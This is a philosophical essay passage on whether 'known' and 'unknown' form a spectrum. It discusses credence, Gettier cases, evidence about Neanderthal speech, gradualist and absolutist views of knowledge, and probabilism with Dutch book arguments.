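# Knowledge and Degrees of Confidence: Whether "Known" and "Unknown" Form a Spectrum

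## Knowledge, belief and confidence

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, belief and evidence. Much of its vocabulary, like that of ordinary speech, is two-valued, meaning that a person either knows something or does not. Newspapers and textbooks likewise describe a matter as "known" or "still unknown". But people also call themselves fairly sure, doubtful or almost certain, and the evidence for most interesting claims gives them some support but does not prove them. This raises the question of whether "known" and "unknown" are two ends of one scale, and if so, whether people should report a position on that scale instead of using the two words. The answer depends largely on what one means by knowledge, belief and confidence.

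### Propositions, belief and evidence

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, regardless of who believes it. Its truth depends on how things are, not on whether anyone can show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) points out that if somebody flips a coin and never looks at it, the proposition that it landed heads may be true even though nobody has any way to tell.

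A person who considers a proposition can take one of three all-or-nothing attitudes to it: believe it, disbelieve it (take it to be false), or withhold judgment. The first of these, full belief, is stronger than thinking the proposition probable, and closer to having settled the question. A spectator who thinks the home team will probably win, but sees a real chance that it will lose, does not fully believe that it will win.

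Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (complete confidence that it is false) to 1 (complete confidence that it is true). Jackson (2020), in *The relationship between belief and credence*, gives the example of someone who believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, with a credence of about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second. Both are full beliefs, so the difference in confidence shows up only in the credences.

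The word "certain" applies both to people and to propositions. A person can be certain that it is raining in Paris when it is dry there, and can be certain of it for no reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* calls this psychological certainty and distinguishes it from epistemic certainty, which a proposition has in light of someone's evidence, such as a doctor's report. Belief seems to require neither kind, since a person can sensibly believe that it will rain tomorrow while admitting that they are not certain of it.

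Evidence is whatever bears on whether a proposition is true, such as an observation, a measurement or a witness's word. Roughly, a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it well enough and the believer holds it because of that support. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then takes a black cat crossing the street as a sign that it is. She had good reason for her belief but did not hold it for that reason, so it is not justified in the sense that matters for knowledge. Some epistemologists instead define justification by whether the belief came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On most accounts, a justified belief can still be false, because good evidence is sometimes misleading.

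### What knowledge requires

Most epistemologists agree that knowing a proposition requires at least a justified true belief in it. The truth requirement is the least controversial. For example, nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't. After the home team wins in a miraculous comeback, fans may still say they "knew" it was going to lose. The usual interpretation is that they are exaggerating and were only very confident. People often use "known" to mean "very confident" outside sport too.

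The justification requirement is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If William convinces himself for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he was right but did not know. The belief requirement has been disputed more. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man, Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets many answers right, including the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603. Radford held that Albert had learned these facts and never forgotten them, so he knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert does believe it tacitly, or that such an unconfident answer does not express knowledge.

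*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that the three requirements of truth, belief and justification are not enough for knowledge. In one example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. He believes his conclusion, it is true, and he had good evidence for it. He still does not know it, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

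Philosophers have proposed many further requirements to exclude such cases, for instance that the belief must not rest on a false step, but no proposal has won wide acceptance. Smith could still fail to know however confident he was, even with evidence as strong as most people ever have. So knowledge is not just a high credence, even one that the evidence supports.

### Unknown to whom?

"Unknown" describes a relation between a fact and a person or group, so the same fact can be unknown to one person and known to another. Gettier makes this relation explicit when he writes that "unknown to Smith" it is Smith who will get the job. A fact can be unknown to someone and still be definite, as the number of coins in Smith's pocket is. In a textbook, "unknown" normally means that no one now alive knows the fact.

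Confidence is also different from degree of truth, if truth comes in degrees. Someone might measure a pizza at 45°C, have no doubt about the reading, and still hesitate over whether "this pizza is hot" is true, because "hot" has no sharp boundary. A better thermometer would not settle the question. Some philosophers and logicians conclude that such a claim can be partly true, and fuzzy logic gives it a truth value between 0 and 1. The unseen coin, however, either landed heads or did not, so a credence of 0.5 in heads does not make "heads" half true. That credence expresses uncertainty, which more evidence can resolve.

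Real disputes often contain some of each, and it helps to deal with the vague wording first.

### An example: did Neanderthals talk?

Neanderthals were a human species, now extinct, whose lineage split from that of modern humans about 600,000 years ago. Whether they had spoken language is partly a matter of degree, because "language" is a little like "hot": a system of communication can have more or less of what modern languages have. A sharper claim, which is plainly true or false, or nearly so, is that Neanderthals regularly talked to one another in words that they combined into sentences, no matter how slowly or with how few vowels. If they did, they knew it. People today find it hard to know because speech does not fossilise, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

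The first such sign seemed to count against Neanderthals. In 1971 and 1972, Philip Lieberman, Edmund Crelin and colleagues reconstructed the vocal tract of a Neanderthal from a skull found at La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France. They used a computer program to explore the shapes the tract could take, and found that it could not produce the full range of human vowels. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, a review by Ekström, Gärdenfors and colleagues (2025), explains a flaw in the method. The reconstruction relied on the angle of the base of the skull to infer the shape of the throat, but work from 1999 onwards showed that in growing children the tongue and larynx keep descending after that angle stops changing.

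Newer reconstructions nevertheless support the same conclusion. On the most generous estimate, the horizontal part of the Neanderthal vocal tract was about 1.3 times as long as the vertical part. In a sample of 55 living adults, the average ratio was close to 1 and the highest was 1.24. The gap is small, and Ekström and colleagues urge caution about it. They also note that nobody has tested whether such proportions would interfere with fluent speech.

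Even at face value, this evidence bears more on how well Neanderthals spoke than on whether they spoke. Lieberman's group itself concluded in 1972 that Neanderthals had an intermediate form of language. *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* (2015) notes that a nonhuman vocal tract permits spoken communication, with somewhat more errors. The reconstructions are therefore rather weak evidence against the proposition as worded above.

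A second piece of evidence is the hyoid, a bone in the throat that anchors muscles of the tongue. In 1989 researchers described a Neanderthal hyoid from Kebara Cave in Israel that differs little in outward shape from a modern one. Similar shape need not mean similar use, but bone remodels itself internally in response to the forces it regularly bears, so its inner structure partly records how it was used. In 2013 *Micro-Biomechanics of the Kebara 2 Hyoid and Its Implications for Speech* reported that the Kebara bone is also very similar to modern hyoids in inner structure and mechanical behaviour, and called this "consistent with a capacity for speech". That cautious wording is appropriate because, although we would expect such a bone if Neanderthals talked, they might have had one even if they did not, since the hyoid is also used in swallowing.

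The most recent evidence is genetic. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) studied stretches of DNA that changed quickly between the human line's split from chimpanzees and its later split from Neanderthals. These stretches make up less than 0.1% of the genome. Among 350 children, variants in the rest of the genome accounted for 3.7% of the differences in how well they repeated sentences, and adding the variants in these stretches raised the figure to 7.7%. The stretches showed no association with non-verbal intelligence.

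Since the stretches evolved before the split, Neanderthals had them too. When the researchers scored ten archaic genomes, eight Neanderthal and two from the related Denisovans, the language-linked score was about 0.9 standard deviations above average. This is suggestive, but Casten and colleagues warn that scores of this kind transfer poorly between populations. Their own results support the warning, because the same ten individuals scored three standard deviations below average for general cognition, based on the rest of the genome, and it would be hard to justify trusting one score while dismissing the other.

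*How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014) raises a more general objection. It argues that the anatomy for speech does not prove that anyone used it for language, and that language does not strictly need this anatomy, since people can sign. Even if both points are right, the bones could still make it more probable that language was used, without proving it.

It seems too strong to say it is known that Neanderthals had spoken language, because all the evidence is indirect and competent people dispute how strong it is. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* (2026) still describes Neanderthal speech as a central debate in the field. "Unknown" is easier to defend, but it conveys very little. It is also unknown whether the number of Neanderthals who ever lived was odd or even, and there is no evidence at all on that question. There is a fair amount of evidence on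 language, and according to Ekström and colleagues, researchers have long agreed that Neanderthals *likely* had it in some form. A reader who asked in 1970 and again in 2026 could have received the answer "unknown" both times and learned nothing of the reconstructions, the hyoid or the genomes. "Likely" at least indicates which answer the evidence favors. A credence would also indicate how strongly, although two researchers with the same evidence might well give different figures.

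### Three theses

Someone who says that "known" and "unknown" form a spectrum could mean any of the following.

1. Confidence comes in degrees.
2. Knowledge itself comes in degrees.
3. A stated degree of confidence should replace the labels "known" and "unknown".

These are easy to run together, and the case for one of them is often taken as a case for all.

Hardly anyone denies that confidence comes in degrees, but philosophers disagree about what graded confidence is. Richard Holton, for example, argues that people cannot form credences, if credences are the precise quantities of probability theory. But Jackson notes that Holton still accepts "partial beliefs" that vary in strength, and that virtually no one rejects credences in a broad enough sense. *Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025) also does without credences and treats confidence as a feeling that people have about their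 own thinking. It takes the existence of degrees as a fact to explain.

Gradualism, the view that knowledge comes in degrees, is a minority position. The opposing view, absolutism, holds that knowing a fact is all-or-nothing. Pavese's *Know-How and Gradability* reports that many epistemologists are absolutists, and quotes Fred Dretske's 1981 claim that "factual knowledge is absolute". Pallagrosi's *Knowledge Comes in Degrees* (2024) also describes absolutism as the default view, but argues against it. Both sides accept that a palaeontologist knows more about Neanderthals than a schoolchild does, in the sense of knowing more facts. Gradualists also hold that a person can know the same fact to a greater or lesser degree.

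Unlike the first two, the third thesis is a proposal about practice. Its merit depends on whether people who adopted it would give accurate figures, whether readers would understand those figures, and what would be lost by giving up the old words. Analyzing the concept of knowledge is not enough to settle these questions.

The proposal could be right even if gradualism is false. Suppose that absolutism is correct, so that a researcher either knows that Neanderthals talked or does not. Knowledge requires truth, and whether Neanderthals talked is in dispute, so the researcher may have no independent way to check whether they know it. Smith, for example, would have wrongly said that he knew. The researcher can still report how strongly the evidence supports the claim, which may well be more useful to others than calling it known or unknown. Gradualism does not establish the proposal either,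 since people find it convenient to call someone tall even though height comes in degrees.

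## Whether knowledge itself comes in degrees

If gradualism is true, "known" and "unknown" are regions of one scale, like "hot" and "cold". Absolutists deny this. They accept that a person's evidence for a fact can keep improving, but they think that once it is good enough for knowledge, better evidence does not make the person know the fact to a greater degree.

Two early defences of absolutism rest on everyday examples. Kavaz (2023), in *Degrees of Knowledge*, quotes Gilbert Ryle's remark from 1949 that "part-trained" is a significant phrase and "part-informed" is not. Ryle thought that people acquire skills gradually but pick up truths fairly suddenly. Dretske compared knowing a fact to being pregnant, and argued that if two people both know that today is Friday, neither knows it better than the other. Kavaz answers Ryle that a fact about quantum mechanics can take far longer to learn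 than how to wink. That is true, but someone can spend years learning a fact without partly knowing it along the way. Dretske's example is a very easy fact, and his point may not hold for harder ones.

### How the word "know" behaves

Stanley (2005), in *Knowledge Ascriptions and Gradability*, made a more systematic case by looking at whether people use the verb "know" as a gradable word. A word is gradable if it accepts degree words such as "somewhat" and "very" and works in comparisons, as "tall" does.

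1. Words for states that come in degrees normally accept degree words and comparisons.
2. "Know", followed by a fact, accepts neither.
3. So knowing a fact probably does not come in degrees.

Silva and Siscoe illustrate the second premise in *Awareness by Degree* by comparing "regret" with "know". Lucy can slightly regret that she left school, and can regret it more than something else. But English speakers do not say that Lucy "somewhat knows" that smoking causes cancer, or that she knows it is raining more than she knows it is hailing. Both verbs take the same kind of clause, so the grammar of the clause cannot rule out the sentences with "know".

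One apparent exception is "knows very well". Stanley treats the phrase as mere emphasis, like "very much" in "2 is very much an even number". Silva and Siscoe find some support for this. An article can be written without being well written, but saying that Lucy knows that smoking causes cancer yet does not know it well sounds close to a contradiction. People also don't say that someone "poorly knows" a fact.

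Emphasis does not explain every case. *The Limited Gradability of "knows"* (Dutant 2007) collects comparisons from published writing, including a sports report that one baseball pitcher "knows even better than" another that durability matters in his job. The word "even" implies that both pitchers know it. Dutant concludes that the comparison is genuine, but that "well" and "better" add their own scale. A half-written thesis is not yet written, and a well-written thesis is not *more* written than a badly written one. Dutant suggests that, similarly, knowing a fact better than someone else means having more evidence for it. Dutant therefore disagrees with Stanley about the language but agrees that knowledge has no degrees.

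*Graded Propositional Knowledge*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives a different explanation of why some comparisons sound odd, based on a distinction between facts that people pick up easily, such as who is president, and facts that take mental effort to grasp. Sixty people rated five sentences from 0 (completely unacceptable as English) to 10 (completely acceptable). Two sentences compared people's knowledge of easy facts, including one that said Sean knows better than Meredith that Obama is president, and averaged 5.28 and 4.93. Three sentences about harder facts, such as that every integer greater than 1 is a product of primes, averaged between 6.93 and 7.35. The post compares this with drawing, where it sounds odd to say that Joan draws random squiggles better than Nathan does but perfectly natural to say that Sarah draws landscapes better than Kate.

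These results weaken the evidence from comparisons, since philosophers have mostly used easily learned facts as examples. They do less to support gradualism itself, because someone who knows better than Paul that every integer greater than 1 is a product of primes can presumably prove it, or at least sees why it is true, and Dutant's account already covers that. The survey also left out sentences with "somewhat knows", which a gradualist needs most.

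Grammar can also make an all-or-nothing state seem to come in degrees. People say that someone knows in part how to do something, or knows how to do it better than someone else. Some philosophers infer that know-how cannot be a kind of factual knowledge, because know-how comes in degrees and factual knowledge does not. Pavese rejects this inference and treats the grading as a superficial feature of language, compatible with an all-or-nothing state. For example, a person who partly knows how to bake bread may know outright how to mix the dough and have no idea how hot the oven should be. If a gradable phrase can describe an absolute state, gradualists cannot rely on "knows better" to make their case. An ungradable verb might likewise describe a state that varies, so Stanley's tests give absolutism some support but do not prove it.

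### Flat, empty and certain

In the 1970s Peter Unger argued for absolutism on different grounds. As Dutant notes, Unger compared "know" to "flat" and "empty", words for the end point of a scale. One road can be flatter than another, but strictly speaking a road is flat only if nothing could be flatter. This kind of absolutism is compatible with a spectrum, since a glass is either empty or not, yet glasses that are not empty can hold different amounts of water.

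Unger went on to argue for scepticism, the view that people know little or nothing. Under magnification almost every surface has bumps, so almost nothing is really flat. Unger held that "certain" works the same way, so nobody is certain of one thing if they could be more certain of another. He also held that knowing something requires being certain of it. Since people could be more certain of almost anything, he concluded that hardly anyone knows anything.

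Dretske agreed that knowledge is absolute but resisted the scepticism. A warehouse with dust on the floor still counts as empty, because dust does not matter to someone looking for storage space. Similarly, he argued, knowing something means being able to rule out every *relevant* alternative, and far-fetched possibilities usually are not relevant. Silva and Siscoe make a similar point about absolute words in general. A person who arrives twenty seconds after the set time is on time for a family meeting but not for a spacecraft launch. (A later section discusses whether the stakes also affect who knows what.) Many epistemologists instead reject Unger's premise that knowledge requires certainty.

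Either reply seems more believable than the conclusion that nobody knows what day it is. But if Unger were right, "unknown" would apply to nearly everything, from the shape of the Earth to the number of Neanderthals who ever lived, and people would need another way to distinguish the two. Presumably they would do it by degree. So even the most extreme form of absolutism gives no reason to use only the labels "known" and "unknown".

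### Knowing the same fact better

Hetherington (2005), in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, uses the example of a surgeon to argue for gradualism, the view that knowledge comes in degrees. A surgeon and a patient both know that the patient has two hands. But the surgeon also knows how the tendons and veins inside them fit together, and so knows more fully *how it is that* the patient has two hands. Hetherington uses this phrase for everything that makes up the fact, including, as its smallest part, the fact itself.

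1. Whoever knows a fact knows, at least minimally, how it is that the fact holds.
2. Whoever knows how it is that a fact holds knows the fact.
3. So knowing a fact amounts to knowing, to some degree, how it is that it holds.
4. People can know more or fewer aspects of how it is that a fact holds.
5. So people can know the fact itself to a greater or lesser degree.

The lowest degree is what Hetherington calls minimal knowledge. Someone who has learned by rote from a reliable source that the Earth orbits the Sun, and knows nothing else about the orbit, has minimal knowledge of that fact. Studying astronomy would improve it. There may be no highest degree, because a fact may have infinitely many aspects. Hetherington therefore measures knowledge by how far it has come from the minimum rather than how far it falls short of an ideal. This gives him an answer to sceptics, who usually describe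 some ideal way of knowing and then observe that people never achieve it.

The weak point is the move to step 5. A woman is a parent exactly when she has one or more children, but a mother of five is not a parent to a higher degree than a mother of one. So even if two conditions always go together and one involves a quantity, the other need not come in degrees. An absolutist can say that the surgeon knows many more facts about hands than the patient does, and understands them better, but does not know to a higher degree that the patient has two hands. Silva and Siscoe quote a similar reply by George Pappas, who grants that a person who can prove Pythagoras's theorem may have firmer knowledge of it than someone who cannot. On their view, this still is not a greater degree of knowledge.

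Hetherington would answer that the anatomical facts are part of how it is that the patient has hands, so learning them enriches the original knowledge. Whether this counts as more knowledge of one fact or knowledge of more facts seems to depend partly on how we choose to use the word "degree".

Even if Hetherington is right, every degree on this scale is a degree of knowledge, and none lies between unknown and known. On his view, anyone who has the how-knowledge to any degree already knows the fact. Most disputed claims, such as the claim that Neanderthals talked, are either not on this scale or not clearly on it.

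### The argument from components

In earlier work, Hetherington measured knowledge by the strength of a person's justification. Pallagrosi has recently defended a version of that idea, arguing that knowledge comes in degrees because justification, a necessary part of it, does. Other gradualists add that belief, or even truth, comes in degrees as well.

The premise about justification is plausible. People say that one belief is better justified than another, and Hawthorne and Logins (2021) report in *Graded epistemic justification* that "justified" clearly passes linguists' tests for gradability. But it is also plausible that being justified is absolute, like being full or straight, and Logins (2024) presents this conflict as a paradox in *The Paradox of Graded Justification*. Perhaps one belief can be closer to being justified than another, as one glass can be closer to being full than another.

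But the main problem is the inference. Lai (2023), in *Epistemic Gradualism's Argument from Components*, calls it a non sequitur, although Lai is a gradualist too. Degrees in the parts of a thing do not guarantee degrees in the whole. For example, whether someone is old enough to vote depends on their age, which comes in degrees. Yet a sixty-year-old is not old enough to vote to a higher degree than a thirty-year-old, since both are past the minimum age. Knowledge could likewise require a certain level of justification without itself coming in degrees.

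The voting-age example also counts against an argument on the opposite side. In an essay also called *Degrees of Knowledge*, McGinn argues that belief and justification come in degrees but knowledge does not, so knowledge cannot be a kind of justified true belief and must be something distinct that depends on such beliefs. But being old enough to vote does not come in degrees either, even though it is purely a matter of age, which does. McGinn and Pallagrosi draw opposite conclusions from the same false assumption, that a whole must be gradable if its parts are.

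### Thresholds and spectra

Lai thinks that gradualists can repair the argument by adding that no clear-cut threshold separates knowledge from the lack of it. This would make knowledge what Lai calls a spectrum concept rather than a threshold concept. Kavaz explains the difference with obesity and the colour red. Doctors count people as obese only above a certain weight ratio, so someone just below it is not obese. Red has no such cut-off, and clear cases pass gradually through less clear ones into orange. Hetherington treats knowledge as a threshold concept with degrees above the threshold, which Lai thinks concedes too much to absolutism.

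Recasting the dispute this way is useful because it includes the cases between not knowing and knowing, where most interesting claims fall. But a concept can have a blurred boundary without coming in degrees. Pregnancy, Dretske's own comparison, is an example. A fertilised egg needs several days to reach the womb and implant, so there may be no exact moment at which a pregnancy begins, but that doesn't make a woman in her eighth month more pregnant than one in her fourth. Speeding is the reverse case, since the limit is exact but drivers can exceed it by a little or a lot.

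An absolutist can therefore accept that knowledge has no sharp threshold and that in borderline cases it is indeterminate whether someone knows. To rule this out, a gradualist has to show that two people who both clearly know a fact, or both clearly don't, can still differ in how much they know it. Lai's spectrum contains more and less typical instances of knowledge, but that may not be enough, because a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin without being any more a bird.

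### The fading cutout

A case in *Gettiered by degrees* (Pruss 2026) seems at first to favour the spectrum view. Someone looks across a field at a cutout of a sheep and takes it for a real one. A real sheep stands hidden behind it. The viewer has a justified true belief that there is a sheep there, but not knowledge, as in Gettier's story of Smith and the coins. Now suppose that the cutout slowly turns transparent as the viewer looks on without noticing the change. By the end, the viewer is looking at the real sheep and knows that one is there. In the middle, some of the white they see comes from the sheep and some from the cutout.

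The belief is true throughout, and the viewer has at least as much reason to hold it at the start as at the end. But the sheep itself plays a smoothly increasing part in causing what they see. The case therefore suggests that whatever separates knowledge from lucky justified belief can come in degrees too, but it does not establish that knowledge does. The viewer may know to a greater and greater degree as the cutout fades, there may be a stretch in the middle where it is indeterminate whether they know, or there may be an exact point at which they start to know. Nothing in the story favors one of these descriptions over the others.

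Pruss does not claim that the case settles the matter, and is more interested in the value of knowledge. If knowledge is better than mere justified true belief, it seems plausible that the extra value grows with the transparency of the cutout. One could then ask whether it grows continuously or linearly, or jumps at some threshold. Pruss says these questions "seem a bit silly", and takes this as some support for the view that knowledge has no distinctive value.

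The viewer in this case can be equally confident from start to finish, and has no way of noticing that anything has changed. So if knowledge comes in degrees, a degree of knowledge would not be the same as a credence, and people could not always tell which degree to report by looking inward.

### Small steps and large differences

Pruss leaves open whether the value of knowledge could jump. Wimmer (2022), in *Reductive Views of Knowledge and the Small Difference Principle*, argues that, in a certain sense, it could not. The small difference principle, which Wimmer takes from Adam Pautz, is that if two properties are very similar in themselves, and one matters in some way because of what it is, then the other matters in a similar way. For example, a strong pain gives the sufferer a reason to want it to stop, and a pain one unit weaker gives nearly as strong a reason.

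Suppose that knowledge is true belief based on strong enough evidence, and that a jury should convict a defendant if and only if it knows that the defendant is guilty. If one jury has just enough evidence and another has slightly less, the two are in almost the same state, but only the first is obliged to convict. If the principle holds, at least one of these assumptions is false. Wimmer applies the argument in detail to the theory that knowing is believing something that would have stayed true in all or enough similar circumstances, and extends it to theories based on evidence, reliability or ability.

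The principle allows small steps to add up to a big difference, because it only compares neighbours. Laws often create sharp cut-offs: a state may tax people who earn €9,000 and not those who earn a cent less. Wimmer sets such cases aside on the grounds that the cut-off matters only because somebody decided that it should. One could also object that the second jury is *nearly* obliged to convict, and that this is similar enough. But other people may reprimand a jury for failing in its obligation, and not for failing to do what it was only nearly obliged to do.

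Wimmer argues against identifying knowledge with something gradable. His conclusion depends on two assumptions he does not defend. The first is that knowledge has this kind of importance, and the second is that at least some of that importance comes from the nature of knowledge itself and not from convention. The jury may be a poor example for the second assumption, since legal systems set standards of proof. But Wimmer needs only one good example, and another candidate is that people are entitled to treat something as a reason for acting if and only if they know it.

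Absolutists can use the argument to keep knowledge distinct from the gradable things it depends on. Wimmer prefers this response, which resembles McGinn's view. Gradualists have to say that the importance of knowledge also increases gradually. This is plausible when the question is how far to rely on a claim, but less plausible for a verdict, because the jury has to choose between two options. Gradualists could reply that people need to draw a line somewhere in such cases and can choose exactly where.

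### Being more or less aware of a fact

Some philosophers treat knowledge as absolute and look for degrees in a related state. Silva and Siscoe propose awareness of facts. Like knowledge, awareness requires truth, since nobody can be aware that it is raining when it is dry. But "aware" passes the tests for gradability that "know" fails. They cite, for example, a *San Francisco Chronicle* writer who had known a man for years and "was only slightly aware that he wrote and directed musicals".

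They compare four people in relation to one fact, that a noise came from a person bumping into a wall.

- Noel sees a janitor bump into the wall, and knows what made the noise.
- Susan sees it too, but has just taken a pill in a psychology study and believes there was a 65% chance that it would distort her senses. The study was a hoax and the pill did nothing. Because of her doubts, she does not form the belief.
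- Bart hears the bump from the next room. He knows that janitors and falling supplies both often cause such noises, and cannot tell which it was.
- Carl lives on the other side of the world and has never heard of the building.

Silva and Siscoe judge that Noel is completely aware of the fact, Susan less so, Bart only slightly, and Carl not at all. The ordering matches the strength of each person's reason to believe the fact, provided that the reason is connected to the fact by more than accident. They add that a person can be slightly aware of a fact without counting as aware of it, just as a damp towel can be wet to some extent without counting as wet. They suggest that knowing a fact requires complete awareness of it. They are also attracted to the stronger idea that knowledge is complete awareness, but have reservations, partly because knowledge seems to require belief and awareness may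 not.

If this is right, there is a scale with ignorance at one end and knowledge at or near the other, and the absolutist's "all or nothing" applies only to the top. The weakest part of the argument is the judgment that Bart is slightly aware that a person made the noise. He has no more reason to think that a person made it than that supplies fell. If supplies had fallen, he would presumably have been slightly aware of *that* instead, even though nothing in his mind would have been different. It seems at least as natural to say that Bart is aware that a person *might* have made the noise.

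In practice, researchers also can't use talk of awareness to report on an open question, because a person can only be aware of something true. A researcher who claimed to be somewhat aware that Neanderthals talked would be implying that they did.

### Degrees of ignorance

A related question is whether ignorance comes in degrees. Philosophers usually define ignorance of a fact as either not knowing it or not truly believing it, and both definitions seem all-or-nothing. Yet people call one another more or less ignorant. Siscoe discusses this gradability in *Knowledge, True Belief, and the Gradability of Ignorance* (2024). Brogaard (2016) had argued in *Ignorance and Incompetence* that "ignorant" and "knowledgeable" are gradable words with borderline cases, like "tall". Part of that argument concerns ignorance of whole subjects, such as chemistry, where the degree could merely reflect how many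 facts a person doesn't know.

Silva and Siscoe, in *Ignorance and Awareness*, define ignorance of a single fact as the absence of awareness. On this definition, someone could neither know a fact nor be ignorant of it, a possibility that *The Ignorance Dilemma and Awareness-First Epistemology* also defends. A possible case is a woman whose lottery ticket has lost but who has not yet seen the result. Many epistemologists would say that she does not know that her ticket lost, because she has only the odds to go on. But she is not obviously ignorant of it either, since the result will not surprise her. If cases like this are genuine, "known" and "unknown" do not cover every case even for a single person and a single fact, at least when "unknown" suggests ignorance.

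*Degrees of Ignorance* (Boyer-Kassem 2026) proposes a scale of ignorance with grades from "very low" to "very high". The scale is ordinal, so the grades have an order but no fixed distances between them. For example, a scientist's ignorance of the fact that the virus behind COVID-19 can spread through aerosols might have been high in spring 2020 and very low by autumn 2021. A group's grade is the middle one of its members' grades. If five members answer "very high", "very high", "high", "medium" and "low", the group's grade is "high". Boyer-Kassem prefers this to averaging because averaging would require assigning arbitrary numbers to the grades, and because a single mistaken grade can shift an average considerably. Boyer-Kassem also advises experts to communicate their degree of ignorance.

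Boyer-Kassem assumes that ignorance has such a scale and works out how to use it, so the proposal is not really an argument for gradualism. The example also works best in hindsight. In spring 2020, a scientist could not have reported being highly ignorant of the *fact* that the virus spreads through aerosols without taking that fact for granted. They could have said how unsettled they found the question of *whether* it does, which is probably more useful for an expert to communicate.

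Basing much on the English word "ignorant" would also be risky. *Is Ignorance About "Being Ignorant"?* points out that many languages have no direct equivalent and express ignorance as the absence of knowledge. It also questions whether the phrase "being ignorant" is a privileged way to talk about ignorance even in English.

### What each side can grant the other

Absolutists can accept nearly everything that gradualists point to. They can agree that evidence, justification and understanding come in degrees, that people may be more or less aware of a fact, and that the boundary of knowledge may be blurred. They can even agree that the surgeon "knows better" than the patient, as long as this describes the surgeon's grounds or understanding. Gradualists can accept that knowledge requires truth, that "somewhat knows" is bad English, and that a fact like the day of the week leaves little room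 for knowing it better. They can also accept that some true beliefs, such as William's lucky guess about the coin, are not knowledge to any degree.

One person has learned by rote that the Earth orbits the Sun, and another is an astronomer. People who disagree about whether knowledge comes in degrees can agree about what each of them believes, on what evidence, and with how much understanding, but still disagree about whether the astronomer knows *that fact* to a higher degree. The dispute is not only about words, because if knowledge is what obliges a jury to convict, it matters whether there is a line between knowing and not knowing, and what determines where it is.

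The disagreement makes little difference to someone writing about Neanderthals, though. Hetherington's degrees apply only once a person knows something, and claiming any degree of awareness of a proposition implies that it is true. A researcher who does not yet know whether Neanderthals talked needs a scale that also applies to false propositions, such as confidence.

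## Confidence as a probability

Most philosophers who work with credences, or degrees of confidence, hold that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability, a view called probabilism. Probabilism sets a standard for rational credence, and its defenders don't suppose that real people always meet it.

### The rules

For a limited number of propositions, three rules are enough.

1. No credence is lower than 0.
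2. A truth of logic, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", has a credence of 1.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

Setting the top of the scale at 1 is a convention, and 100 would work as well. The third rule matters more. A proposition and its negation cannot both be true, but one of them must be, so the two credences have to add up to 1. A researcher who is 70% confident that Neanderthals talked should therefore be 30% confident that they did not.

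The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a less obvious case. Nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. If she wrote more than five, she wrote exactly six or more than six. By the third rule, the credence in "more than five" is the sum of the credences in "exactly six" and "more than six". By the first rule, the credence in "exactly six" cannot be negative, so the credence in "more than five" must be at least as high as the credence in "more than six".

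These rules place few limits on how confident someone can be in any single proposition. Someone who is 1% confident that Neanderthals talked and 99% confident that they didn't obeys the rules just as well as someone with the opposite credences.

### Measuring confidence by betting

It is not obvious why confidence should add up like this. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if a credence were simply the strength of a feeling, it would be hard to see why people ought to feel it at full strength about every truth of logic. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring confidence by its effect on what people choose. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley considers this solution to the problem of measuring partial belief still unsurpassed in many ways.

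People can put a number on confidence as they do on mass, by comparing it with a standard. They can say that a chunk of iron has a mass of 2 kg because it balances two copies of a standard kilogram. For confidence, the standard can be a bet that pays £1 if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false. If someone's credence in rain tomorrow is *x*, the bet on rain is worth on average *x* × £1 + (1 − *x*) × £0 = £*x* to them. So if they would as soon buy the bet as sell it at 60p, their credence in rain is 0.6.

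Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, which breaks the rules. They are willing to buy both bets at 60p each.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, price 60p | +40p | −60p |
| Bet on no rain, price 60p | −60p | +40p |
| Total | −20p | −20p |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If both credences had been 0.4, the person would have been willing to *sell* both bets for a total of 80p, and would have had to pay out £1. Mathematicians have proved that a Dutch book exists against anyone who breaks any of the rules and bets in line with their credences. They have also proved the converse, that no Dutch book can be made from ordinary bets against someone who obeys the rules. Hájek stresses in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument needs both results, because if everyone were open to sure losses, the threat of them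 would be no reason to obey the rules.

This argument is weak if taken literally. Few people meet a bookmaker who would exploit them this way, and those who do can refuse to bet. The person would also be willing to sell both bets at 60p, and would then gain 20p for certain. It is more convincing to treat the loss as a sign that the person's valuations are inconsistent. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so holding both is the same as holding £1, yet the person values the pair at £1.20.

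This version assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone, which isn't always true of money. Hájek mentions someone who could pay a bus fare with two prizes together but not with either alone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* deals with this by imagining a second person who has the same credences but wants only money, and wants every pound equally. Whether credences are rational presumably doesn't depend on what the person who has them wants, so if the second person's credences are irrational, the first person's are too.

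### Bets that nobody can settle

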